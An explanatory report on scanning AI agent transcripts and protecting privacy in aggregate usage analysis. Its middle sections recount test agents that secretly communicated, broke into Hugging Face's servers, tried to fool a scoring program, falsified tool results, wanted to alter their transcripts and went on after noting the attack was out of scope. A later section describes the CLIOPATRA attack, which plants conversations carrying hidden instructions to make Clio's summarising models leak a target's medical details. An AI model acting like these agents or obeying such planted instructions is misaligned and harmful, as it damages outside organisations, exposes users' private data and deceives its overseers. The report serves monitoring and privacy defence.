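According to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, a single agent transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. A person reading at ordinary speed would need about 15 hours to read 300,000 tokens. Tools such as Transluce's Docent and the open-source Inspect Scout therefore use a language model to answer the same question about every transcript and point people to the passages worth reading.

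According to Transluce, Docent helps an analyst turn a loose description such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure that a model, called a judge, applies to each transcript separately. Transluce's *Search and clustering* explains that the analyst can require the judge to cite passages, which Docent displays as links to the transcript. A human reviewer can then read the passage showing the treasurer's login instead of trusting a summary of it.

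Docent can also group the results. In one example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, an analyst uses it to check whether each agent tried to open files that don't exist, and if so which files and why, and then to cluster the failures by cause. Anthropic Insights clusters conversations first, and the analyst then looks for trouble among the clusters. Docent's order suits a behaviour that somebody has already defined. Docent also shows the inputs, prompts and outputs of each step, so a colleague can check how the analyst reached a result.

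The British government's AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout. The institute became interested in transcripts through its tests of AI agents, whose results it mostly reports as average pass rates. Its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that these averages can hide important differences. For example, two agents might both fail 40 percent of their tasks, one because it lacked the skill and the other because a missing file made the tasks impossible.

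The basic unit in Scout is a scanner, a function that reads part of a transcript and returns a result. Some scanners look for fixed patterns of text, and others ask a language model a question. Meridian Labs gives the example of a yes-or-no question about whether the model appeared to solve the task in a way the user didn't intend, but warns that this wording is too simple for real use. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, Scout can also import transcripts from other products, including Anthropic's Claude Code. A company could therefore scan the agents its own staff use.

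An analyst rarely words a scanner's question well on the first try. NIST, which contributed to a joint paper on the method with UK AISI, describes designing and validating a scanner as a loop. Suppose reviewers label 200 transcripts by hand and find 20 in which an agent exceeded its scope. The analyst first asks, "Did the agent do anything unauthorised?", and the scanner flags 60 transcripts, including 18 of the 20, for a precision of 30 percent and a recall of 90 percent. She reads the false flags and finds that many concern agents that only discussed a forbidden step. She then rewrites the question to exclude such cases and require a quotation of the action. The scanner now flags 24 transcripts, 17 of them correctly, which raises precision to 71 percent and lowers recall to 85 percent. She still needs to test the new question on fresh transcripts, because she fitted it to the first 200.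 Precision will be much lower in ordinary traffic, where such behaviour is probably much rarer than 1 in 10.

A scanner may have to read a long transcript in parts. The user's instructions are usually in the first part, while the unauthorised action may be in a much later one. For a scope rubric, the analyst should probably attach the authorisation to every part so that the judge doesn't have to guess what the agent was allowed to do.

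### The Hugging Face incident and its warning signs

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit one specified flaw in a program. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and from 8 to 13 July they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 took part in the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an internal research model. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards for the tests.

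OpenAI's staff had seen several signs of trouble by then.

| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use an earlier message board, and saw unauthorised internet access | Agents went on communicating in June |
| 27 June | An alert for suspicious network activity led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using a shared service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
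| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of the service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert for unusual activity involving internal accounts | OpenAI began the investigation that uncovered the attack |
| 20 July | Credentials in files the agents had stored matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced | OpenAI connected the two cases and stopped the tests |

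The intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July, and OpenAI took nine days to connect it with its own agents. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. The failure to act seems more serious. The June alert worked, and responders correctly traced it to the agents and their message board. However, the alerts were designed to detect familiar signs of a computer intrusion, and OpenAI says that the leaders of incident response in early July didn't recognise the significance of the agents' communication. If a threat model had listed "agents that should be isolated leave messages for one another" as an indicator and explained why it mattered, the on-call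 staff might have stopped the test in June.

OpenAI now uses models to monitor the written reasoning and actions of agents in more of its training and testing. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face in July. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behaviour with hindsight, so the system may do much less well on the next incident.

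### How METR searched the transcripts

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. They worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it values at about $400,000. That is roughly $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts in the final set. Anthropic's 2024 estimate was less than a tenth of a cent for each short conversation, but METR did far more than one pass over the text, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens.

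On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They could trace only three of the 15 messages that concerned Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and concluded that the transcripts contained about 30 percent of the relevant activity.

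For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler criterion and supplied the transcript of every agent that had apparently accessed the message board. When the investigators repeated the test on this larger set, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the probable author of 6 more. The larger set captured over 90 percent of the activity, whereas selecting transcripts by known signs of an attack had missed most of it.

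Nobody could read all of this in the time available. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models, search the full set for twelve kinds of behaviour. For each stretch of transcript, the model listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other instances of the model then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports. These are some of the results:

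| Question | Result | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent take part in the attack? | About 700 agents did | Some may have taken part only briefly |
| Did it want to alter its own transcript? | At least 20% of agents | Earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50% |
| Did it falsify the recorded result of a tool call? | At least 96 transcripts, about 7% | The scan missed several cases that the investigators knew of |
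| Did it consider warning a person? | 3 to 6 agents, none of which did so | The scan produced 10 flags, so about half or more were wrong |

The gap between 20 and 50 percent shows how much a rate can depend on the rubric, so anyone who quotes such a figure should include the definition. A broad question can also miss cases. METR's earlier search for deception missed the falsified results, which the investigators discovered through follow-up work. They then wrote a separate question about tampering.

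Warnings were scarce, which matters to anyone who hopes that agents will report one another. Many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Yet the scan found no agent that tried to tell a person. Some considered it but decided it was outside their task or saw no way to do it.

METR acknowledges that its analysis agents missed a large amount of data in one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which may have made the agents' conduct look more innocent or their cooperation more impressive. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident, accounting for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR found no instance of the model lying in its analysis but isn't confident that it would have noticed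 one. A model from another developer would have been a useful check, though it would probably have had some of the same faults.

### Questions the records left open

The agents' motives are still uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's technical report likewise describes an attempt to find solutions. METR concluded that most agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, the analysis model tagged 97 as interested in the scoring program and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The tags overlap, and METR didn't have time to check them carefully. An agent could easily have had both aims, but the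 verdict under the scope rubric is the same either way.

The two reports also disagree about whether tampering affected the records. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR says that agents changed some of the results in the transcripts it read. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". They may be referring to different logs, but METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, so neither report reconciles the two claims. All the falsified results METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it can't rule out more skilful tampering, which would have been harder to find.

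The records also had ordinary gaps. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but not the time of each action, so the investigators estimated those from clues such as an agent checking the date. When they tested the method on known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. System resets had also erased some records of the agents' activity. A provider that wants to be able to reconstruct incidents should record the time of every tool call and keep the log where the agent can't access it.

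OpenAI chose the period under review, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives as 7 to 13 July. METR gives an official start of 26 June, but almost everything it read dates from 7 July or later. The review therefore left out the earlier message boards and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. It also didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks an investigation should explain this and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

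Much of what METR and OpenAI learned about the agents' awareness comes from their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This reasoning was often candid. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR also looked for agents that planned to disguise their reasoning to fool the scoring program, and found no evidence of this. Written reasoning has since become a less reliable record, according to OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. A rubric should therefore base the verdict on evidence from actions and use the reasoning only to judge awareness. An incriminating line is strong evidence that the agent knew what it was doing, but not finding one is only weak evidence that it didn't.

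### From tests to everyday use

The rates in METR's report don't apply to ordinary users. The 1,300 transcripts came from agents that had found the message board, so the 700 attackers are more than half of that group but at most about 3.5 percent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched. The test conditions also made the behaviour more likely. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in. A threat model could list both conditions, since customers also give agents impossible tasks, usually without knowing it.

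After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise outside systems during the same test. The rate was more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions in OpenAI's coding product, Codex, would have flagged most of the dangerous steps. Both results suggest customers face a much lower risk than the test implies. But they come from OpenAI's own experiments on a known incident, and a hundredfold reduction can still leave many cases when millions of people use a product.

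OpenAI also searched millions of past training and test runs. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, while the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. A scan that only counted unauthorised communications would have missed this change, which is a good reason to grade harm separately from the verdict.

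Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring of written reasoning on the coding agents its own staff use. It paid less attention to research workloads, where the attack began. This was understandable, since coding agents work on the company's real software while tests are supposed to be sealed off. But a low rate of unwanted behaviour among the monitored agents would have been weak evidence about the agents in the tests. OpenAI now aims to monitor every workload in which a model has access to tools.

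Anthropic found its own incidents by searching old records, starting two days after OpenAI (2026) disclosed the Hugging Face attack. By the end of the month, it had announced that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Some of the transcripts were already months old, but Anthropic now had a clear description of what to look for, namely an agent in a security test that reaches a real outside system. A search for break-ins would probably still have missed behaviour like the false homicide tip that Anthropic disclosed in October, because the agent used a public form.

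## Keeping personal information out of aggregate results

The investigators who studied the Hugging Face attack had to visit OpenAI to read the agents' transcripts. A provider can inform far more people if it releases only the descriptions and sizes of groups of conversations. In 2026 Anthropic gave three outside research groups the names, descriptions and sizes of clusters from Anthropic Insights, but no conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, the company hopes to expand the programme. It has also published the clusters for anyone to download.

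Aggregate results can still expose somebody. For example, a cluster named "Help the treasurer of a village choir hide a gambling debt" wouldn't give the treasurer's name, but any member of the choir could identify the treasurer.

### The privacy threat model

In August 2026 Anthropic published a threat model for this kind of exposure. It covers four harms.

| Harm | What the attacker learns | Anthropic's example |
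|---|---|---|
| Identity linkage | That a particular person used Claude, or what they discussed with it | A named person discussed their bankruptcy |
| Attribute disclosure | A sensitive fact about an identifiable person, even if the data never states it | Somebody has a serious medical condition |
| Small-group disclosure | A fact about the members of a small, recognisable group | Something sensitive about one local religious congregation |
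| Organisational disclosure | A non-public activity of an identifiable organisation | A company's unannounced product plans |

The last is a matter of commercial confidentiality more than personal privacy, but Anthropic includes it.

The attacker is based on the "motivated intruder" described by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator: a competent person who wants to identify someone in the data and will use any public source. Anthropic assumes that he also has the most capable AI models, knows how Anthropic Insights works and can read its earlier releases. He works from outside the company. The threat model doesn't cover what Anthropic's staff could learn from the tool, or what a hacker could learn by breaking in.

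Anthropic decides whether data is anonymous using three tests from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The choir cluster fails all three because its description fits only one person (isolation), and a reader could match it to a list of officers on the choir's website (linkage) and learn that the treasurer has a gambling debt (inference). A cluster called "Ask for advice about gambling debts" would pass because it might describe thousands of people and reveals nothing about any one of them.

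An attack can succeed without singling out one person. An attacker who narrows down the people behind a cluster about swimming to twenty has done little harm. Anthropic considers it much more serious if the cluster is about advice on ending a romantic relationship. The threat model therefore sets no fixed minimum for how many possible people must remain. That is reasonable, but it means two companies could use the same threat model and reach different decisions about the same cluster.

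Anthropic doesn't count facts about very large groups as harms, however sensitive the subject. It also accepts that readers can sometimes work out a number it has withheld. If 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, the remaining one must show high frustration. Anthropic treats such an inference as a harm only if it leads to one of the four disclosures in the table.

### Clio's four layers

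Tamkin and colleagues gave Clio, the 2024 version of the tool, four layers of protection. First, the model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out private information, so it might reduce the choir conversation to "The user asked how to hide a debt from a club". Second, the program drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Third, the model that describes the remaining clusters also has instructions to leave out private information. Fourth, another model audits each description and removes those that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. For the 2026 programme, Anthropic's staff also read every cluster name and description before releasing them.

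The auditing model uses a scale from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). A score of 3, which is acceptable, means the details might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. Tamkin and colleagues used this model to measure how much private information from 5,000 conversations remained at each stage. It gave a 1 or a 2 to about 10 percent of the raw conversations and about 1.5 percent of the summaries. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

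This is good evidence that the layers remove most names and addresses, but weaker evidence that no personal information gets through. If clusters had 100 conversations on average, 5,000 conversations would produce only about 50 clusters. A system that leaked in 5 percent of clusters would still have about an 8 percent chance of showing no leak among 50. The measurement also depends on the auditing model, which correctly classified about 98 percent of 1,237 test examples. But the researchers had created the private examples by inserting fictional details, such as names and addresses, into harmless descriptions. The model may still miss details that identify someone indirectly, such as a role only one person holds, like treasurer of a village choir.

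*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured what can happen without such layers. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted unique strings, such as fake email addresses and telephone numbers, in about 60 percent of them. A program then clustered the conversations and described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Planted strings appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any (96 percent). Only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings leaked (about 3 percent), because the program quoted few conversations. A company that published such descriptions could expose somebody in nearly every cluster, though the risk to each user would be fairly small.

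Mehta then required at least 25 conversations per cluster and added a filter that deleted anything in the format of an email address, telephone number or postcode. The leaks fell to zero, and the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The lack of leaks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter targeted the same formats as the planted strings. It would have missed the description of the choir treasurer, which has no special format. The test also doesn't apply directly to Clio, whose models are instructed to paraphrase.

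### Planting conversations to expose one user

Nobody was trying to defeat the protections in these tests. In *CLIOPATRA*, three researchers tried to, using a copy of Clio on their own computers. In each trial, the copy analysed 1,000 real chats from WildChat, a public collection, together with one artificial medical chat, the target. The researchers repeated this with 100 different targets. Each target mentioned a patient's age, gender and symptoms, and a disease from their medical history. The attacker knew the age, the gender and one symptom, and had to pick the disease from a list of 47.

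Suppose the attacker wants to learn about a colleague, a 47-year-old man who is short of breath. He plants 49 conversations about a man of the same age with the same symptom, so that Clio is likely to group them with the colleague's conversation. If the minimum cluster size is 50, Clio publishes a description of the cluster only if the colleague's conversation joins it. The planted conversations also contain hidden instructions telling the models that write the summaries and the description to keep the details and mention the patient's medical history. Only the colleague's conversation contains a medical history, so the disease in the description must be his.

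The researchers tried this on copies of Clio built with Claude models and with three families of open models: Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

| Models used in the copy of Clio | Diseases the attacker named correctly | Chats for which a cautious attacker gave an answer | Share of the cautious answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |
| Llama | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
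| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98% |

A language model that knew only the age, gender and symptom guessed the right disease for 22 percent of the targets. The first column of results includes such guesses, because the attacker resorted to them when the clusters revealed nothing. The attack therefore added 17 percentage points to this baseline with Claude models.

The cautious attacker is more worrying. He answers only when he finds a description that matches his colleague and names a disease, so he knows when to trust his answer. His highest success rate, 65 percent, was against Qwen models, for which nobody had adapted Clio's instructions. His 17 percent rate against Claude models is a better guide to Anthropic's tool, though the researchers had to use a newer Claude model than Anthropic used in 2024 for the cluster descriptions.

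The first layer often failed to remove the disease. Even before any attack, the Claude model left it in 49 percent of the summaries and the patient's gender in 53 percent. The researchers count the disease as a leak even if it doesn't identify anyone, because Anthropic presents Clio as protecting private information in a broad sense, which they argue should include medical details. They also had the attacker look for secret API keys, which work like passwords, in artificial requests for help with building an app. He recovered 56 of 100, though the test favoured him because each request contained an instruction to reproduce the key exactly.

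When the researchers gave the auditing model 163 cluster descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease, it flagged none of them. It gave more than half the top score, on the grounds that they contained no names and the medical details were generic. A better auditing model probably wouldn't solve this. A description of a middle-aged man with a common illness appears to cover 50 people. It identifies one person only because the attacker wrote the other 49 conversations, which the auditing model had no way to detect.

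Human reviewers might find it odd for a cluster to give one patient's age and symptoms, so the researchers wrote a version of the attack that disguises the description as a harmless request. With Claude models, the share of descriptions that mentioned the patient's age, gender or symptoms fell from 100 to about 15 percent, and the attack worked almost as often as before. The researchers didn't test whether real reviewers would have removed the disguised descriptions.

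The attack becomes much less effective as the number of chats grows, because the planted conversations are less likely to end up in the same cluster as the target. In a test with Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms could extract the disease from 26 percent of targets among 1,000 chats, 8 percent among 10,000 and 2 percent among 100,000. The last figure is imprecise because it represents only two of the 100 targets. The targets were also unusually easy, because the researchers had instructed a model to include the age, gender, symptoms and medical history in every one, while a real user might mention only shortness of breath.

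### The dispute over whether the attack is practical

Anthropic had its 2026 clusters tested by the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. For two weeks, the lab's testers tried to identify users or cause any of the harms in the threat model. They had $1,000 of Claude credit and an offer of more. They did not identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic doesn't consider this a violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

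The testers received finished clusters, so they could not plant conversations. Anthropic discusses planting separately and concludes that it is possible, but that the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". An attacker wouldn't know what question the study was asking, or when to plant conversations, because Anthropic publishes the sampling period only afterwards. The planted conversations would then have to be picked in the random sample, form a tight cluster and get past the reviewers.

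The current version of *CLIOPATRA* argues that the audit doesn't rule out its attack, because an outside researcher knows the study's question in advance, and he or an acquaintance could plant the conversations. This is a gap in Anthropic's threat model, which considers a stranger who plants conversations and a dishonest researcher who designs a harmful study, but not a researcher who plants them. The paper's three researchers have a stake in the argument, since one of them also helped develop Urania, a rival system with formal privacy guarantees.

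Even a researcher who knew the question couldn't control the sampling. Suppose Anthropic analyses 1 percent of all conversations and he needs 49 planted conversations in the sample. If he planted 4,900, he would get 49 on average but fall short nearly half the time. Planting about 6,500 would give him enough 98 percent of the time. But his colleague's conversation would still have only a 1 in 100 chance of being in the sample, and he could do nothing to improve that.

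If the attack then works 2 percent of the time, as it did with 100,000 chats, the overall chance is about 1 in 5,000. An attacker who tried it on 5,000 people could expect roughly one success, but at 6,500 conversations per target he would have to plant about 32.5 million. This isn't impossible, since malicious actors reportedly do send AI services millions of conversations, as the researchers point out, but it would be a very expensive way to learn about one person's illness. Requiring 1,000 accounts per cluster would make it more expensive, because the attacker would have to plant more than 100,000 conversations per target, from at least 999 accounts.

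Sampling protects customers much less when a small company runs an open-source version of Clio on all their conversations. The target's chats are then certain to be included, and there may be only a few thousand others. For Anthropic's own studies, a more informative audit would let testers create a few accounts as targets and then try to expose their information by planting conversations. This would put nobody's privacy at risk, and it would measure how practical the attack is instead of relying on argument.

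### Differential privacy

Clio's protections depend on language models following instructions and on assumptions about what an attacker can do. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on either. Take two collections of conversations, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains one extra conversation. Let M be a procedure that produces results from a collection and includes some randomness. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

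Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one conversation can change the probability of any result, and smaller values give more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions, such as 1 in 100,000.

With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72. Suppose that without a certain woman's conversation there is a 10 percent chance that the published results mention kidney disease. Including her conversation can raise that chance to at most about 27 percent, ignoring δ. An attacker who started out 50 percent sure that her conversation was in the collection could become at most 73 percent sure. With ε = 5, that limit rises to 99.3 percent.

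Programs usually achieve differential privacy by adding random noise to counts. Suppose ten conversations in a collection mention kidney disease if the woman's is included, and nine if it isn't. With one standard kind of noise and ε = 1, the program publishes the true number 46 percent of the time, and each of the two numbers next to it 17 percent of the time. It would therefore publish "10" 46 percent of the time if her conversation was included and 17 percent of the time if it wasn't, a ratio of about 2.72. A reader who sees "10" has learned a little, but can't be confident that her conversation was included. This is true even if he wrote the other nine conversations himself, which is why differential privacy protects against planted conversations.

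Tamkin and colleagues considered it difficult to apply such a guarantee to Clio because the tool produces free text, and adding noise to a sentence is harder than adding it to a number. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by reducing each cluster to keyword counts before a model writes anything about it.

1. A language model summarises each conversation, and another model converts the summary to an embedding, as in Clio.
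2. A differentially private version of k-means calculates the centres of the clusters. Each conversation joins the nearest centre, but the program never publishes which conversation went where.
3. The program adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that fall below a minimum.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The program counts how often each keyword occurs, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common keywords.
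5. A language model writes a name and description using only these keywords.

The last step is the most important protection against planted conversations. The model that writes the description is never given a conversation or a summary of one, so hidden instructions can't reach it, and its description can't reveal more than the noisy keywords do. The list of 200 keywords also needs protection, since a rare word could identify someone. Liu and colleagues take the list either from public conversations or, using a differentially private method, from the private ones.

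### What Urania loses

Each step that uses the conversations adds to the total privacy loss, measured by ε. In the setting that Liu and colleagues call "high privacy", ε totals 5: 2 for the cluster centres and 1 each for the keyword counts, the cluster sizes and the keyword list. They tested several settings on a public collection of chats and compared the topics with those from a simplified version of Clio without a privacy guarantee.

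| Setting | Total ε | Topic similarity to the simplified Clio (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | none | 0.907 |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 0.723 |
| Low privacy | 14 | 0.461 |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 5 | 0.078 |

At a total of 5, almost nothing remains of the original topics, yet the guarantee allows one conversation to make a result 148 times more likely. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at very low privacy to 300 at high privacy. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the clustering step, which places many centres far from any real conversation when there is a lot of noise. Better clustering methods might therefore recover some detail.

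The surviving descriptions are also vaguer. When a user wanted to extract the last character of a file with a command-line script, the simplified Clio put the conversation under "Scripting and Command-Line Task Automation Requests", while Urania put it under "Software Development, Version Control, and Educational Resources". A conversation about whether the assistant spoke Russian ended up under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because "Russian" wasn't on the keyword list.

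A language model that compared the two systems' descriptions chose Urania's in 62 to 70 percent of cases. But it gave both systems average scores below 1.4 out of 5, so both sets of descriptions were poor. Liu and colleagues suspect that human readers would be more likely than the model to notice the lost detail.

They also tested whether a simple detector could tell if one sensitive conversation was among 100. It scored 0.53 for Urania and 0.58 for the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The difference is small, and the detector was too weak to threaten either system much. *CLIOPATRA* reports a harder test, using a simplified Urania built with Claude models. The cautious attacker's answers were correct 48 percent of the time at ε = 25 and 65 percent at ε = 50, compared with 100 percent against Clio. The formal guarantee is practically meaningless at such high values of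 ε, so Urania's partial success came from noise that happened to mislead this attacker, and a different attack might do better.

The guarantee also covers only single conversations, not everything a person has written. If somebody has ten conversations about the same illness and ε is 1, the limit for all ten together is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Covering all of a user's conversations would require more noise or a cap on how many each user contributes. Liu and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

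### What the guarantee costs a search for rare misuse

A provider's safety staff sometimes need to find out about a single conversation, which differential privacy prevents. Suppose a differentially private tool raises a false alarm about poisoned food in 0.1 percent of the months in which nobody has asked about it. If ε is 1 and one user asks, the chance of an alarm that month is at most about 0.27 percent. Better software can't raise this limit, because any tool that exceeded it would break the guarantee. With four such conversations in a month, the limit is about 5 percent. The guarantee allows for a reliable alarm only when there are seven or more.

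In practice, Urania would need many more than seven. When it builds its keyword list from private conversations, it adds noise to each keyword's count and accepts the keyword only if the result exceeds a threshold:

τ = (1/ε′) · ln[(e^ε′ + 2δ′ − 1) / ((e^ε′ + 1) · δ′)], rounded up

Here ε′ and δ′ are ε and δ divided by the maximum number of keywords per conversation. With ε = 1, δ = 1 in 100,000 and up to five keywords per conversation, the threshold is 55. A keyword that occurs in 100 conversations is almost certain to be listed, and one that occurs in 60 has about an 80 percent chance. If three accounts have ten conversations about a new way to blackmail dentists, a keyword specific to their method has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting onto the list.

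Clio's minimum cluster size has a similar effect. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that even without the minimum, the tool isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, because it is designed to find patterns across many conversations. Anthropic's safety runs have no minimum, so a cluster from three accounts can appear in the results. Users' privacy then depends on which staff may see the results and on the rules for identifying the person behind a flagged conversation.

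Differential privacy removes much less useful information once the staff know what they are counting. Suppose a provider has closed 240 accounts for selling fake reviews and wants to publish the number. Each account changes the total by at most one, so added noise can protect everything an account holder has written. With ε = 1, the published figure would be between 237 and 243 about 97 percent of the time, accurate enough to show a trend. If the provider had closed only two accounts, the same noise could make the figure anything from zero to five, and other companies would learn almost nothing from it. They would learn more from a written threat model that described the two account holders' method and left out anything that could identify them or their victims.

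## Estimating what the scanning misses

A provider that has closed 240 accounts for selling fake reviews can check those decisions by reading what the accounts wrote. It is much harder to find out how many sellers it missed, because nobody has read the conversations that its detectors didn't flag. The provider can still estimate recall, the share of sellers its detectors caught, by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations, comparing two detectors or planting test accounts.

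### Reading a random sample

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 unflagged conversations, chosen at random, and find nothing wrong. If the true share of bad conversations were p, the chance of such a clean sample would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If 0.1 percent of unflagged conversations were bad, a random sample of 3,000 would contain no bad ones about 5 percent of the time. Reviewers who find none in such a sample can therefore rule out any rate above 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. In general, the upper limit on the rate after a clean sample is about 3 divided by the number of conversations read. But if the provider has ten million unflagged conversations a month, a rate of 0.1 percent would still mean 10,000 bad ones.

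This is good enough for common problems but nearly useless for rare ones. In the earlier base-rate calculation, there were 100 scam conversations among ten million. Even if the detectors had missed all 100, a sample of 3,000 would have had only about a 3 percent chance of including one. To rule out a rate that low, reviewers would have to read 300,000 conversations. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours, nearly all of it spent reading innocent people's private conversations.

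A model could do the first reading. At Anthropic's 2024 estimate of less than a tenth of a cent per conversation, reading 300,000 conversations would cost under $300. If the model wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of them, people would have about 300 false alarms to read. However, a model with the same blind spots as the detectors will also miss what they missed.

Reviewers can use their time better by concentrating on conversations that the detectors nearly flagged. Suppose there are 100,000 of these, and 6 in a random sample of 3,000 turn out to be bad. That suggests about 200 in the whole group, though because of sampling error the true number could be anywhere from about 70 to 440. The estimate doesn't cover the other 9.9 million conversations, which would include any kind of misuse that the detectors don't recognise at all.

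### Comparing two detectors

The second method comes from ecology, where researchers catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. For a provider, the two catches are the accounts that two different detectors find.

Suppose one detector finds 60 accounts that reviewers confirm as fraudulent, and another finds 50, including 30 of the first detector's 60. The second detector has caught half of the accounts that the first one found. If it also caught half of all the fraudulent accounts, its 50 are half of the total:

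N = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the detectors found 80 different accounts (60 + 50 − 30), so about 20 escaped both. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the total from about 84 to 115.

The weak point is the assumption that the second detector does as well on the accounts the first one missed as on the ones it found. In practice, both tend to find the easy cases. Suppose there are 200 fraudulent accounts, and half of them write in a slang that neither detector recognises. Between them, the detectors still find 80 of the other 100, and the formula still gives a total of 100. The provider thinks it has missed 20 accounts when it has missed 120.

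The estimate can also be too high. A detector for English and a detector for Spanish will flag few of the same accounts, and an overlap of 10 instead of 30 would give an estimated total of 300. False flags have a similar effect if reviewers don't remove them first. If 10 of the 60 accounts and 10 of the 50 were innocent, and none were in the overlap, the correct calculation would be 50 × 40 / 30, or about 67.

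A probe and a text classifier make a better pair than two text classifiers because their errors are less alike. A source outside the provider's scans, such as complaints from victims, is better still. The agents' message board served this purpose in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but few kinds of misuse leave such a complete second record.

### Planting test accounts

The provider can also have staff or hired testers open accounts and behave as a threat model describes. It knows which accounts are fake, so it can count how many the scans catch. If they catch 34 of 40, the recall for that threat is 85 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 70 to 94 percent. The people who review flags shouldn't know about the test, so that it also measures how often they wrongly dismiss a flag.

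The result applies only to threats that someone thought to plant. A provider with no threat model for fake reviews won't plant any fake reviewers, and a recall of 85 percent for investment scams doesn't show how many fake reviewers its scans would catch. Even for a known threat, the test will be too easy if the testers follow the same description that the engineers used to train the detector. Cases first discovered through an outside complaint make better test scripts, because the scans missed them.

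Planted accounts are probably the best regular check on known threats, and random review can find common problems that nobody has described. None of these methods gives a useful figure for misuse that is both rare and unknown.

### Use that the provider can't scan

All three methods measure what the detectors miss within the records a provider holds. Some misuse never enters those records.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, and its developer then receives no prompts, replies or account details to scan. For the same reason, nobody knows how much of this use there is. Download counts are a poor measure of it, since one copy might serve thousands of people and another might never be run.

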